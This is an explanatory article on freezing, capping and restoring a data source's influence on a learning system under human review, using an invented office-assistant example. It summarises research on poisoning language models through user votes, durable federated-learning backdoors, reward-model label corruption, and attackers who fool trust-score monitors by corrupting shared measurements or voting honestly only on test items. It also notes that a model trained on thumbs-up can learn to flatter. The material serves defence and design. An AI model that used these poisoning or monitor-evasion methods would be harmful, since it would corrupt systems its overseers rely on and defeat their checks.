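# Freezing and restoring a data source's influence on a learning system, with human review

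## What it means to suspend a data source

Suspending a data source means stopping a learning system from using the source's data, while keeping the data so that the source can be restored later. Suspension is needed because many systems learn from many sources. A chat assistant learns from its users' ratings, a shared medical model from the hospitals that train it together, and a software agent from the web pages and documents it has saved. When there are many sources, some will be faulty, careless or hostile, and others will look suspicious for a while but turn out to be fine.

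A *source* is a person, organisation, sensor, website or program whose data the system learns from, if the operator can tell that data apart from everyone else's. A *flag* is a signal, from software or a person, that a source may be unsound. An operator who receives a flag can *cap* the source, which limits its future effect to a maximum above zero, or *freeze* it, which sets that effect to zero but keeps whatever the operator would need to restore it. A human reviewer then confirms or reverses the freeze. The *gate* is the whole process, from the flag to the source's return or removal.

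In this invented example, a company runs an office assistant for 1,000 organisations. Their staff vote answers up or down, and each organisation sends about 100 votes a week. Every weekend the company trains the assistant on that week's 100,000 votes, starting from the previous week's *weights*, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Organisation A joined in week 10. In week 30, before the weekend's training, a monitoring program flags it because its votes have begun to favour answers that recommend one supplier. Someone may be manipulating the votes, or the staff may like the supplier.

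Although the company could pick out single votes, there is a case for treating the whole organisation as the source. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains a language model to name the dataset behind an answer. The paper argues that developers in practice audit, reweight, isolate or remove whole datasets, and that removing only the flagged items often leaves a bad dataset's influence behind. The drawback is that if a single employee is at fault, freezing Organisation A also freezes the votes of all their colleagues.

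### Three routes into a learner

The assistant in the example learns by *gradient updates*. The training program measures the model's error on a batch of data, works out which way each weight would have to move to reduce that error (the gradient), and moves all the weights a small step that way. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, add one factor to this rule:

new weights = old weights − η × w × gradient

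Here η is the step size and w is a trust weight between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the data count in full, at w = 0.2 they count for a fifth, and at w = 0 they change nothing. In the original scheme, w applies to an experience or type of experience, and the system sets it without human review, using signs of how steadily it is learning. An operator could also apply w to a source. Capping Organisation A would then mean keeping its w below some limit, and freezing it would mean setting w to 0.

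A source can have more influence through this route than its share of the data suggests. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers, then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on those votes mixed with normal feedback. With 100 hostile items among 10,000 clean ones, the model picked the false financial news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice tests, against 34 per cent with no hostile items. Success depended much more on the number of hostile items than on their proportion. The effect was mostly far weaker when the model answered in its own words. False facts appeared in those answers only when there were many hostile items, in 16 per cent of answers when half of 10,000 items were hostile. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 per cent of coding answers when only a tenth of 2,000 items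 were hostile. Organisation A's 100 votes are part of a much larger pool than any of these, but a share of one in a thousand does not guarantee that they are harmless.

In *federated learning*, by contrast, the data never leave the contributors. A central server sends the current model to its clients, which might be hospitals or phones. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the weights, and the server averages these changes into the next model. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) describes the original averaging rule, in which the server multiplies each client's update by that client's share of all the data. The paper also points out that a hostile client can gain influence by reporting a larger dataset than it has. If Organisation A held 100 examples but claimed 10,000, its share would rise from 0.1 per cent to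 about 9 per cent (again illustrative). To freeze a client, the server leaves its update out of the average. A reviewer has less evidence here, because the server receives the updates but never the examples behind them.

The remaining route does not change the weights. Some agents save records as they work, such as documents, notes, and summaries of past conversations. When a new task arrives, a search adds the most relevant records to the model's input. A record affects the agent only when the search returns it, so a freeze has to make the search skip the source's records. It also has to cover *derived records*, which are summaries or notes that the agent wrote from the source's material and saved under its own name. The search will keep returning a derived record unless the agent recorded its *provenance*, meaning which source it came from.

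### Forward and past influence

A source's *forward influence* is the effect it can still have on the system. Its *past influence* is the effect its data have already had on weights or stored records. A freeze acts only on forward influence. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), a study of models that recognise how engaged a person is, makes much the same distinction. It separates methods that clean data before or during training from revising a finished model once someone has judged part of its data harmful. It notes that most work on bad labels does not extend to revising the finished model.

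A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that suspending a data source does not undo what a network has already learned from it. They trained a two-layer network to sort inputs into ten classes over 20,000 steps. For the first 6,000 steps they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, and after that they used correct labels. Stopping the wrong labels did not reverse any of the weight changes they had caused. The later, correct labels contradicted what the network had learned, overwrote it and raised accuracy to about 98 per cent. The researchers also tracked predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads probability over the possible answers. Entropy fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low afterwards, which they interpret as a lasting internal mark of the early mistakes. That interpretation is open to doubt, since ordinary training on correct labels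 also makes a network more certain.

Such data do not always arrive. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, and honest contributors have no reason to send examples containing that trigger. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a test on a standard set of small images in which hostile clients took part for 400 rounds and honest clients then continued training without them. The backdoor stayed highly effective with the paper's new attack and faded gradually with older ones. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that strong backdoors weakened fast at first and then lingered at a lower level for hundreds of rounds. In one configuration, the success rate never settled below 20 per cent in the 919 rounds after the attack ended. Both papers set out to build durable attacks, so their results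 are weak evidence about a faulty sensor or a careless rater, but they do show that freezing a source and waiting does not always clean the model.

The company starts each weekend's training run from last week's weights, which takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The 2,000 votes that Organisation A sent in weeks 10 to 29 have therefore already influenced 20 successive versions of the assistant, and removing that influence takes separate methods, such as selective unlearning or partial retraining. If the company instead retrained the assistant from scratch every weekend on all the votes it had kept, leaving Organisation A out of the next run would remove both its forward and past influence.

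### The freeze and its alternatives

The company could ignore the flag, and it would lose nothing if the suspicion was wrong. But if the suspicion was right, another 100 hostile votes would influence the weights each week, and their accumulated effect would be hard to undo.

Down-weighting slows the accumulation but does not stop it. It suits data that are biased in a known way but still carry information. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeated improvements to a deployed chat model, describes something similar applied to a whole class of feedback. It reports that models built to predict users' thumbs-up were unsafe to train on directly. For instance, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained to collect thumbs-up can learn to flatter. The team stopped optimising for the signal but kept it as one additional score for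 ranking candidate answers, which did not require judging any particular user. A reduced weight is less reliable against a deliberate attacker, who may be able to compensate by sending more data.

Zhang and colleagues also prefer soft weights because, they warn, hard filtering risks losing information permanently when an early judgement is mistaken. This is a fair objection to deleting a source, but it is weaker against freezing one, because a frozen source's new data go into a *hold buffer*, a store that training does not touch, and are still there if the reviewer reverses the freeze. The company cannot recover the lost time, however. During a *false freeze* (a freeze of a source that was sound), the assistant serves its users without that source's recent votes. Adding them a month later will not produce exactly the model that adding them on time would have, since the order of training data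 affects the result.

If the company deletes Organisation A's votes and the organisation turns out to be sound, those votes are lost. If it was hostile, the votes' effect stays in the model's weights, but the company has destroyed the evidence that would show what they taught the model.

Rolling back the whole model does remove a source's past influence. The company reloads the copy it saved at the end of week 9, before Organisation A's first vote, and so removes all of A's influence. But this also removes everything the assistant learned from the other 999 organisations in the 20 weeks since, nearly two million votes on the illustrative figures. If the company kept those votes, it can train on them again, which means repeating 20 weeks' computing. Otherwise, the contributions of organisations that nobody suspected are permanently lost.

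Mistakes made by freezing a source are therefore the easiest to correct, but freezing may not be the best option overall. That depends on how often flags are right and how long reviews take.

### A precedent in data protection law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) includes a version of this idea, called "restriction of processing". Article 4(3) defines it as marking stored personal data "with the aim of limiting their processing in the future". Like a freeze, it applies only to future processing.

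Article 18, as the European Union adopted it, lets a person demand restriction in four situations. The one most like flagging a source is when the person disputes the data's accuracy, and the restriction then lasts as long as the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) needs to check them. The other three are when the controller is weighing the person's objection to the processing, when the processing was unlawful but the person prefers restriction to erasure, and when the controller no longer needs the data but the person needs them for a legal claim. During the restriction, the controller may store the data but may use them in other ways only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for reasons of important public interest. The controller must inform the person before lifting the restriction.

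Article 4(2) counts erasure as a form of processing, so a controller cannot settle the dispute by quietly deleting the contested data. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, explains in *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* that most actions other than storage, including deletion, need the person's permission. Article 19 also requires the controller to tell everyone to whom it has disclosed the data about the restriction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. By analogy, a company that passes its votes on to a partner would have to tell the partner about a freeze.

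The analogy has limits. Article 18 gives the right to the person whom the data describe, who uses it against the controller, whereas in the gate the operator acts against a contributor. The regulation does not cover sensor readings that concern no identifiable person. Article 18 also does not mention models that have already learned from the data. And the regulation can end a freeze early, because the exceptions to erasure listed in Article 17 do not include keeping data for a possible later review.

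### The states a source passes through

With a gate in place, a source is always in one of six states. The sequence below is a design based on reasoning, and each experiment described above is relevant to at most one part of it.

| State | Forward influence | What can change the state | What the operator must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Full | A flag from software or a person leads to a cap or a freeze | The source's label on every item, the training runs that used it, and a copy of the model from before each run |
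| Capped | Limited, above zero | A further flag leads to a freeze; a reviewer can lift the cap | The earlier weight, the flag and its reason, and any data that the cap kept out |
| Frozen | Zero | The freeze itself opens a review | New data in the hold buffer, with dates, and the source's stored records as they stood |
| Under review | Unchanged while the review lasts | Only the reviewer, who confirms or reverses | A fixed copy of the evidence, and the decision with its reasons |
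| Restored on probation | Rising in steps, under closer checks | Passing the checks makes the source active; a new flag freezes it again | The schedule of steps, and which held data entered training and when |
| Removed | Zero | Only a person, on appeal | The decision, and the provenance needed to find past influence |

Software may cap or freeze a source, since a person can easily reverse either action. It has to be able to do this without review because a weekly training run goes ahead whether or not reviewers have met. Removing a source requires a person's decision. If software could do it alone, anyone who learned how to trigger its flags could get a rival removed.

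The reason to keep software from restoring a source is less obvious, since automatic recovery can work. In Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning tests, trust in corrupted feedback fell, settled at a low level, and rose again without intervention once the feedback became reliable. That is the right behaviour for a repaired sensor. But a patient attacker could exploit it by sending honest data until trust returned, and the researchers do not claim that their signals suffice against an opponent who adapts. A person therefore decides whether to restore the source, and the source goes on probation even after approval.

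The active state has the longest list of things to save, even though nobody suspects the source yet. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, takes a similar position out of concern about attackers planting hidden loyalties in advanced models. It prefers that AI companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, and possibly keep the data to guide audits after training. It also warns that companies may have to start building the infrastructure well before the risk appears. Likewise, if the company in the example began labelling votes by organisation only in week 30, it could freeze Organisation A from that day, but it could not find the 2,000 votes already in its archive.

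## Deciding when a source should be capped or frozen

The software that flags Organisation A acts before anyone has looked at the votes, so the company has to set a rule for it in advance. The rule should take into account how likely the source is to be bad, and how the harm a bad source does compares with the benefit a sound one brings. To estimate that likelihood, the company can measure the model's performance with and without the source, compare the source statistically with others, check its data against known facts, or look for gaps in its provenance.

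### Performance with and without the source

The most direct test of a source's effect is to train the model twice, once with the source's data and once without, and compare the results on *held-out* data (examples that neither model trained on). *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), a paper on choosing which training data to keep, describes this test for single examples and notes its main limitation, which is that the remaining data and the randomness of training can hide an example's effect. They can also hide the effect of a source that supplies one vote in a thousand.

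In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much bad data a model can be trained on while its accuracy still looks ordinary. The experiment used *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between two answers to give the better answer a higher score. Developers then use those scores to train a chat assistant. Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 choices, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of them, and trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. On 8,552 held-out pairs, Wu recorded how often each model scored the preferred answer higher (its accuracy) and how far apart the two scores were on average (its margin).

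The reward margin halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong in the smaller model and about 33 per cent in the larger one, while accuracy hardly moved. The smaller model lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10 per cent of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20 per cent and 4.5 with 30 per cent. But the damage did matter when Wu used the models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet the corrupted model's scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

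These results suggest that the company would learn nothing about Organisation A from a with-and-without test. Suppose all of A's votes, 0.1 per cent of the total, were reversed. Wu found a loss of 0.9 points at 10 per cent corruption, which scales down to 0.009 points, or less than one of the 8,552 test pairs. Wu did find statistical tests that detect 10 per cent corruption, but they require training several models or having one known to be clean.

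Random swaps are also a mild form of corruption. When Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the closest scores, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. An attacker who concentrates on closely scored pairs therefore does more damage per vote. The study is limited because production reward models are usually larger, the dataset already contained an estimated 10 to 15 per cent noise, and Wu did not run full reinforcement learning with the corrupted models.

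Asking the people who gave the labels may not help either. In a separate experiment, Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. If a fault in the assistant's voting page reversed some of Organisation A's votes, its staff might well defend the reversed votes as their own.

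Retraining for every flagged source takes a lot of computation, so some methods estimate a source's effect from a single trained model. *For-Value* (2025) found that the performance of one common family of these methods, those based on *influence functions*, varied widely between saved copies of the same model. The variation did not follow the model's error on held-out data, so the company would have no simple way to choose a copy.

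### Distance from other sources

The statistical distance between datasets can be measured without retraining the model. *Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2026) discusses valuing a source by how close its data are to the data the final model must handle, and it counts an individual annotator (someone who labels data) as a source. The company could do something similar by comparing Organisation A's pattern of votes with everyone else's.

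A large distance from the other sources shows that a source is unusual, but not why. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) measures how far each client in federated learning has drifted from the rest, and lists attacks, labelling errors and real changes in a client's data as possible causes. Hospitals that use different scanners also produce different images, and a model that will serve all of them needs those differences in its training data.

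Sound but unusual sources therefore receive more than their share of false flags. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for poisoned data on a mixture of three clean image collections of equal size. The filter wrongly removed 20 per cent of the mixture, including 41 per cent of one collection but under 6 per cent of another. On single collections, the same filter removed 5 to 10 per cent. The experiment used one training run per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an overall false-flag rate can clearly hide a much higher rate for one source.

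Comparing a source with its own past avoids penalising it for having always differed from other sources. *STAR-FL* (2026) keeps a running average of each federated client's updates and flags a client whose latest update points in a different direction. In its tests, the attackers poisoned their data every third round, so their updates kept changing direction. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) instead monitors the training error that each client reports. It detected a client whose reported error suddenly began to jump and kept that client's weight low for several rounds, in effect capping its influence.

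Both methods detect abrupt changes, so they are likely to miss slow drift. If Organisation A shifts its votes slightly each week, its running average shifts too, and no single week looks unusual. The company can reduce this problem by also comparing each week with a fixed reference, such as A's first ten weeks. This comparison still misses a source that was bad from the start, because its behaviour is consistent.

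### Sources that agree and are wrong

Comparisons between sources also fail when the bad ones agree. *STAR-FL* sorts clients into two groups and assumes that the smaller group is malicious. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods which look for outliers in the transmitted data all need malicious senders to be a minority. One person with many false accounts can break that assumption, and so can honest sources that copy the same mistake.

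*CAVA* (2026) gives an extreme example from an unusual setting, in which each label names a class that a picture does *not* belong to, and a wrong label names the picture's true class. One scoring method trained 50 simple classifiers on random samples of the data, then rated each label by how well the classifiers that had not seen it could predict it. With ten classes and 5 per cent wrong labels, the method separated good labels from bad ones perfectly. With 15 per cent, it ranked nearly all the wrong labels as the most valuable. The change comes at 10 per cent because, above that rate, the wrong label is the most likely single label for a picture, so the classifiers learn to predict it.

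Even a few corrupted measurements can mislead a monitor if it has nothing independent to check them against. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studied this in a simulated mobile network, where a safety monitor must take control from a learned program before any cell becomes overloaded. In one test, five software agents each read some of the network's measurements and reported what they inferred. A trust score compared each agent's report with what the others' reports predicted. The attacker altered measurements so that a safe network and an overloaded one looked the same.

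All five agents reported the correct inference from what they saw, so their reports stayed broadly consistent. No agent's trust weight fell below 0.48 (the maximum was 1), although the network left its safe range at step 16 and later reached 35 times the permitted limit. When Al-Eryani checked the score on ordinary faults, the weight of an agent whose report was wrong fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The score could therefore recognise a single bad reporter among good ones, but not an error that the agents shared.

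Al-Eryani argues that this holds for any monitor that reads only the agents' messages and models of those agents, because an attacker can influence everything the monitor reads. The remedy is to add measurements that the attacker cannot alter. In a simulated ring of six cells, adding a third trusted counter raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from one to six, which was every channel that relied on phone reports. The simulation used a simplified model of a small network, and the main attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's behaviour exactly. When that knowledge was off by 1 per cent, the monitor detected the attack in 92 per cent of trials.

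For the assistant, an independent measurement could be a set of answers that the company's own experts have already rated. The company would mix these into the answers shown to Organisation A and count how often A's votes disagree with the experts'. Agreement among the other 999 organisations would not affect the result. But such checks cover only the topics the company chose, and they work poorly for matters of taste, which have no correct answer. An attacker who recognises the test answers can also vote honestly on those and dishonestly on the rest.

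Checking more sources against each other is no substitute for this. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) explains that a detector may catch most random errors and still miss a coordinated change that alters the final decision.

### Broken provenance

A provenance check can flag data regardless of their content, so it can stop harmful data that pass every statistical test. It might flag a batch of votes that arrives without an organisation's label, or a file that has changed since its owner signed it. Forethought suggests that if attackers could create poisoned data midway through training, an AI company could treat all data generated at that stage with extra caution and add them only after tracking and vetting their provenance.

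A provenance check can also stop harmless data, since a software upgrade may delete labels by accident. Data with intact provenance can still be misleading. Al-Eryani describes a phone that accurately reports poor reception that its owner caused on purpose. The report passes every security check because nobody forged anything. Similarly, if someone is paying Organisation A's staff to favour a supplier, the staff's votes will carry valid labels.

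### What a flag implies about one source

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when bad sources are rare. Suppose that 10 of the company's 1,000 organisations are bad and that the monitoring program flags 90 per cent of bad sources and 2.6 per cent of sound ones. It will flag 9 bad organisations and about 26 of the 990 sound ones, so a flagged organisation has about a 26 per cent chance of being bad (9 in 35). These numbers are illustrative, though the false-flag rate has a source.

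Puppala (2026), in *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, simulated 180 days of operation for 240 devices from 12 vendors, of the kind that owners add to their vehicles after buying them. The devices trained a shared model and sent requests to install software updates, which the system could allow, challenge or quarantine. The system wrongly quarantined 2.6 per cent of normal requests. Puppala had chosen its thresholds to keep this rate below 3 per cent on validation data, so the result partly reflects that target. The rate also covers requests to install software, which are quite different from organisations that supply votes.

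The devices' contributions to the shared model are a closer comparison. The system scored each contribution from 0 to 1, based on its size and direction, its effect on held-out data, the device's security checks, and its consistency with the device's earlier contributions. The system accepted contributions above 0.62 if they also passed its fixed security checks, rejected those below 0.45, and reduced the weight of those in between. With no attackers present, it rejected 2.5 per cent and reduced the weight of 6.1 per cent. When a fifth of the selected devices were hostile, it still accepted about 19 per cent of the hostile contributions. These results all come from synthetic data, and the paper is not fully consistent. For example, it gives the detection rate of ordinary federated averaging under the same attack as 0.690 in a table and 0.612 in the text.

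Puppala's system has a useful step before quarantine for uncertain cases, called a challenge. The system can collect more data, send the case to a person, or require the device to prove again that its software is genuine. Puppala included this step because a real change, such as a heatwave that affects temperature and voltage readings, can make sound devices look suspicious.

The company could challenge a flagged organisation in the same way, for instance by checking its votes against expert ratings. Suppose, again for illustration, that this second check clears 80 per cent of sound organisations and wrongly clears 10 per cent of bad ones. About 8 bad and 5 sound organisations would remain flagged, and the chance that a flagged organisation is bad would rise from 26 to 61 per cent. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, so running the same program on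 the same votes would add almost nothing.

Repeated testing also makes false flags more likely. If the program tests every organisation weekly and wrongly flags 2.6 per cent of sound ones each time, a sound organisation has about a 75 per cent chance of at least one false flag in a year, assuming the errors are independent. Kaminsky and colleagues used a statistical method that avoids this problem. In their experiments, each robot received a series of trust values between 0 and 1 for every communication link and computed a range for the link's true average. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, the range contains the true average at every step, however often the robot checks.

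A robot accepted a link only once the whole range was above one half. In 35 trials, five honest robots faced nine malicious identities and never accepted a compromised link. The researchers note that the test also works in the other direction, because a sound link's range has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling wholly below one half. Freezing organisations when their range falls below one half would wrongly freeze at most about 50 of the 990 sound ones on average over the system's whole life, compared with roughly 740 falsely flagged in one year of weekly tests.

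However, this method is slow. At the 5 per cent setting, the robots needed about 40 trust values per link to classify every link correctly, and an organisation that produces one value a week would take nine months to supply that many. The method also assumes that the attacker cannot manipulate the detector, and that a link is either sound or compromised throughout. If Organisation A scored 0.8 in each of its first 20 weeks and 0.2 from then on, its average would take another 20 weeks to fall to 0.5. The company therefore needs a faster signal for sudden changes, even though that signal will produce more false flags.

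False-flag rates can also rise sharply on unfamiliar data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of malware detection, considers a stream of new programs in which one in 1,000 is malicious. Its filter sends about 0.2 per cent of programs for closer inspection when they were built with familiar tools, and about 30 per cent when they were not. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious add-ons for AI agents, found a similar rise. For harmless add-ons from one collection, the false-flag rate was 11 per cent when the detector had trained on other items from that collection, and 64 per cent when it had trained on none of the collection. The two test sets differed, so the comparison is not exact.

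If the company's false-flag rate rose to 30 per cent, its program would flag about 297 sound organisations along with the 9 bad ones, so a flagged source would have only a 3 per cent chance of being bad. A sudden rise in flags may therefore mean that the detector no longer fits the data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* recommends monitoring for this. Over 14 months, a threshold meant to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless files flagged as many as 0.62 per cent in one month, while the usual overall measure of detector quality barely changed.

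### When freezing is worth it

Let p be the chance that a flagged source is bad, H the harm that a bad source does each day, and B the benefit that a sound one brings each day. Leaving the source active gains B with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p. Freezing it gains and loses nothing. Freezing is therefore better when the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit:

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

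If a bad source does 20 times as much harm as a sound one does good (H = 20 and B = 1, both illustrative), the threshold for freezing a source is a 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, chance that it is bad. A flag that implies a 26 per cent chance therefore justifies a freeze, even though the source is probably sound. If the false-flag rate is 30 per cent, the chance falls to 3 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the source should stay active. With these values of H and B and the rest of the example unchanged, freezing on a single flag is worthwhile if the false-flag rate is below about 18 per cent.

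The rule depends on accurate estimates of H and B. If H were 2 instead of 20, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and the company should investigate flagged sources without freezing them. B also varies between sources. The assistant loses little benefit when one of many similar organisations is frozen, but it would lose much more from freezing Organisation A if that were its only source of feedback in Welsh. As long as the daily figures stay constant, the length of the review affects the total benefit lost and harm prevented, but not which option is better. Freezing all 35 flagged organisations for ten days would lose 260 units of benefit from the sound ones and prevent 1,800 units of harm from the bad ones.

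Deletion prevents the same harm as freezing, but for every sound source deleted, the company permanently loses the data and the benefit it would have had after restoring the source. This loss is L. Deletion's only advantage is saving the cost of storage and review, C, so it beats freezing when C is greater than (1 − p)L. If L is 300 units and C is 5 (also illustrative), p must be above about 98 per cent. This assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly; mistakes would reduce freezing's advantage. If p is 26 per cent, deleting every flagged source would permanently remove 26 sound organisations to remove 9 bad ones.

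### When a cap is better

Uncertain evidence alone does not justify capping a source at a weight w between 0 and 1. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to w, the expected daily result is w × [(1 − p)B − pH]. The best weight is 1 when the amount in brackets is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an intermediate weight is never better than both.

A cap can beat both extremes only if harm grows faster than benefit as the source's influence rises. Suppose that the benefit is Bw and the harm is Hw². The expected result is then (1 − p)Bw − pHw², which is greatest at

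w = (1 − p)B / (2pH)

If this is more than 1, the source should keep its full weight. For p = 0.26, the best weight is about 0.07. The table shows illustrative results for H = 20 and B = 1.

| Chance that the source is bad | Result per day if active | Best weight | Result per day at that weight | Result per day if frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 1 (no cap) | 0.79 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0 |
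| 26% | −4.46 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |

At 26 per cent, the best cap is barely better than a freeze, and a small error in the estimate of harm would remove the advantage. Caps are more useful when suspicion is weak, around 5 per cent in this example. At that level, leaving the source active and freezing it give nearly the same result, and an intermediate weight is clearly better than either.

Whether real harm grows this way depends on how it is measured. In Wu's experiment, accuracy fell by 0.9 points at 10 per cent corruption and by 17.4 points at 50 per cent, an accelerating loss that favours a cap. But the smaller model already reversed its preference on 11 per cent of test pairs at 10 per cent corruption, and on only 20 per cent of them at 30 per cent corruption. By that measure, much of the harm occurs at low corruption, and a cap would prevent less of it than the formula suggests. Some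 of the reversals at low corruption may be ordinary variation between training runs.

The company also has to decide how to apply a low weight. *ANML* (2026), a proposal for weighting training data by contributor, compares dropping the lowest-weighted items with sampling every item in proportion to its weight. Dropping them protects the model more, while sampling lets a doubtful source keep a little influence. *ANML* multiplies several scores, so 0.1 for verification and 0.15 for track record multiply a contributor's weight by 0.015, while 0.8 on both multiplies it by 0.64. One low score is therefore enough to restrict a source, although a patient attacker can build up a good track record.

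### How much of the source to freeze

The company can freeze all of Organisation A's votes, only its votes on one topic, or only a particular batch. *ANML* gives a reason to freeze the whole source: poor methods usually affect everything a contributor produces, so errors in one part make errors elsewhere more likely. An attacker can also move to another topic if only its votes on the first are frozen.

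When only part of a source's input is faulty, freezing just that part loses less useful input. *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery* (2026) describes a guard of this kind for a system that chooses its own experiments. The guard compares a chosen group's share of the proposed experiments with its share of all available candidates. If the ratio exceeds a threshold set from clean and random runs, the guard quarantines that group and fills the gap with the next-best candidates, so the rest of the work continues. The company could likewise compare the share of Organisation A's votes that concern its favoured supplier with the usual share, and freeze only those votes if the ratio is too high.

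Freezing only A's supplier-related votes is better than freezing all its votes only if the company is at least 86 per cent sure that a bad Organisation A would be bad on that topic alone. This figure assumes that supplier-related votes make up 5 per cent of A's total, and uses the same illustrative values as before (p = 0.26, H = 20, B = 1). If A is sound, the narrow freeze keeps 95 per cent of its benefit. If A is bad and the harm extends to other topics, the calculation counts the full harm as continuing. If A is bad only on this topic, it counts A's other votes as worth nothing. A known cause, such as a supplier's competition that rewards staff for certain votes, might justify 86 per cent confidence, but an unexplained statistical signal would not.

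Freezing a batch suits faults with a clear start and end, such as a sensor that gave wrong readings between two calibrations, or votes that lost their labels during a software upgrade. The company needs a date on every item and evidence of when the fault started and ended. If it knows when the fault started but not whether it has ended, it should freeze everything that has arrived since then and hold new data until it finds out.

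## Capping or freezing a source while a model is being trained

To restrict Organisation A, the company has to change how the training program uses Organisation A's votes. In the weighted update described earlier, the company can freeze the source by setting its weight w to 0, or cap it by keeping w below a limit. It can also cap the source by shrinking any of its gradients that exceed a certain size (*clipping*), or by limiting how many of its items enter training.

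Training programs usually average the gradients from many sources at each step. Suppose nine sources each push one of the model's weights up by 1, and a tenth pushes it down by 5.

| Treatment of the tenth source | Its push | Sum of all pushes | Divided by | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Weight of 0.2 | −1 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Clipped to size 1 | −1 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
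| Frozen, still dividing by ten | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Frozen, dividing by nine | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |

The weight and the clip give the same result only because the push is 5. If the tenth source pushed down by 50, a weight of 0.2 would let through 10 and turn the average negative (−0.1), while the clip would still let through only 1. Clipping therefore protects better against a source that can make its gradients larger. But it does little against a source that pushes gently in the same direction for months, and it also shrinks the occasional large gradient from an honest source that has found a real mistake in the model.

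The program has to clip each source separately. Many training programs clip the gradient of the whole batch, which would change nothing here because the average of 0.4 is already below 1. Separate clipping takes more computation because the program has to compute a gradient for every source. If the program uses a weight instead, it can multiply each item's error by w and then compute one gradient for the batch, which takes less computation.

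Limiting the number of items works if the push of −5 comes from five votes worth −1 each, because admitting only one vote reduces the push to −1. It has no effect if the push comes from a single vote worth −5.

### Who gains when a source is frozen

Dividing by nine instead of ten after the freeze is called *renormalising*. It raises each remaining source's share from a tenth to a ninth, so a bad source that nobody has flagged has 11 per cent more influence. If the company doesn't renormalise, the whole step is 10 per cent smaller, as if the company had reduced the step size for every source.

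If the company freezes 35 of its 1,000 organisations and renormalises, the influence of each remaining organisation rises by 3.6 per cent. If it freezes the 306 that its program would flag at a 30 per cent false-flag rate, the rise is 44 per cent. A hostile organisation can therefore increase its own influence by getting others frozen.

The choice matters less with Adam, a widely used *optimiser* (the part of the program that turns gradients into steps). Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If every gradient shrinks by a tenth, Adam soon takes steps of nearly the original size. For the same reason, a low w has little effect if the program trains on one source alone for a long stretch, so Organisation A's votes need to be mixed with other organisations' votes for the cap to work.

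### Influence that a zero weight leaves in place

Setting w to 0 stops Organisation A from adding new gradients, but an optimiser with *momentum* also reuses old ones. At each step, it multiplies a running total v by a fixed factor, often 0.9, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights by the result:

v(t) = 0.9 × v(t−1) + gradient(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η × v(t)

Here θ(t) is the model's weights at step t, and η is again the step size. A gradient g moves the weights by ηg in the step when it arrives, by 0.9ηg in the next, by 0.81ηg in the one after that, and so on. These movements add up to 10ηg, so 90 per cent of the gradient's total effect comes after the step when it arrived. After ten steps, 35 per cent is still to come, and after 44 steps, 1 per cent.

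If Organisation A had contributed the same gradient at every step for a long time, the momentum left at the freeze would have the same effect as nine more such gradients. This effect is small in a run of several thousand steps. It matters more in a short run, or if the last batch before the freeze produced an unusually large gradient.

The company can remove this residue by setting v to zero, but it also loses the other sources' momentum, which takes a few dozen steps to rebuild. It could instead reload a copy of the weights and v from before the suspect batch. Removing only A's part would require a separate running total for A, as large as the model. Adam also keeps a record of past gradient sizes. This record typically fades by 0.1 per cent per step, so about 37 per cent of a gradient's contribution remains after 1,000 steps. It affects how far each weight moves, but not in which direction.

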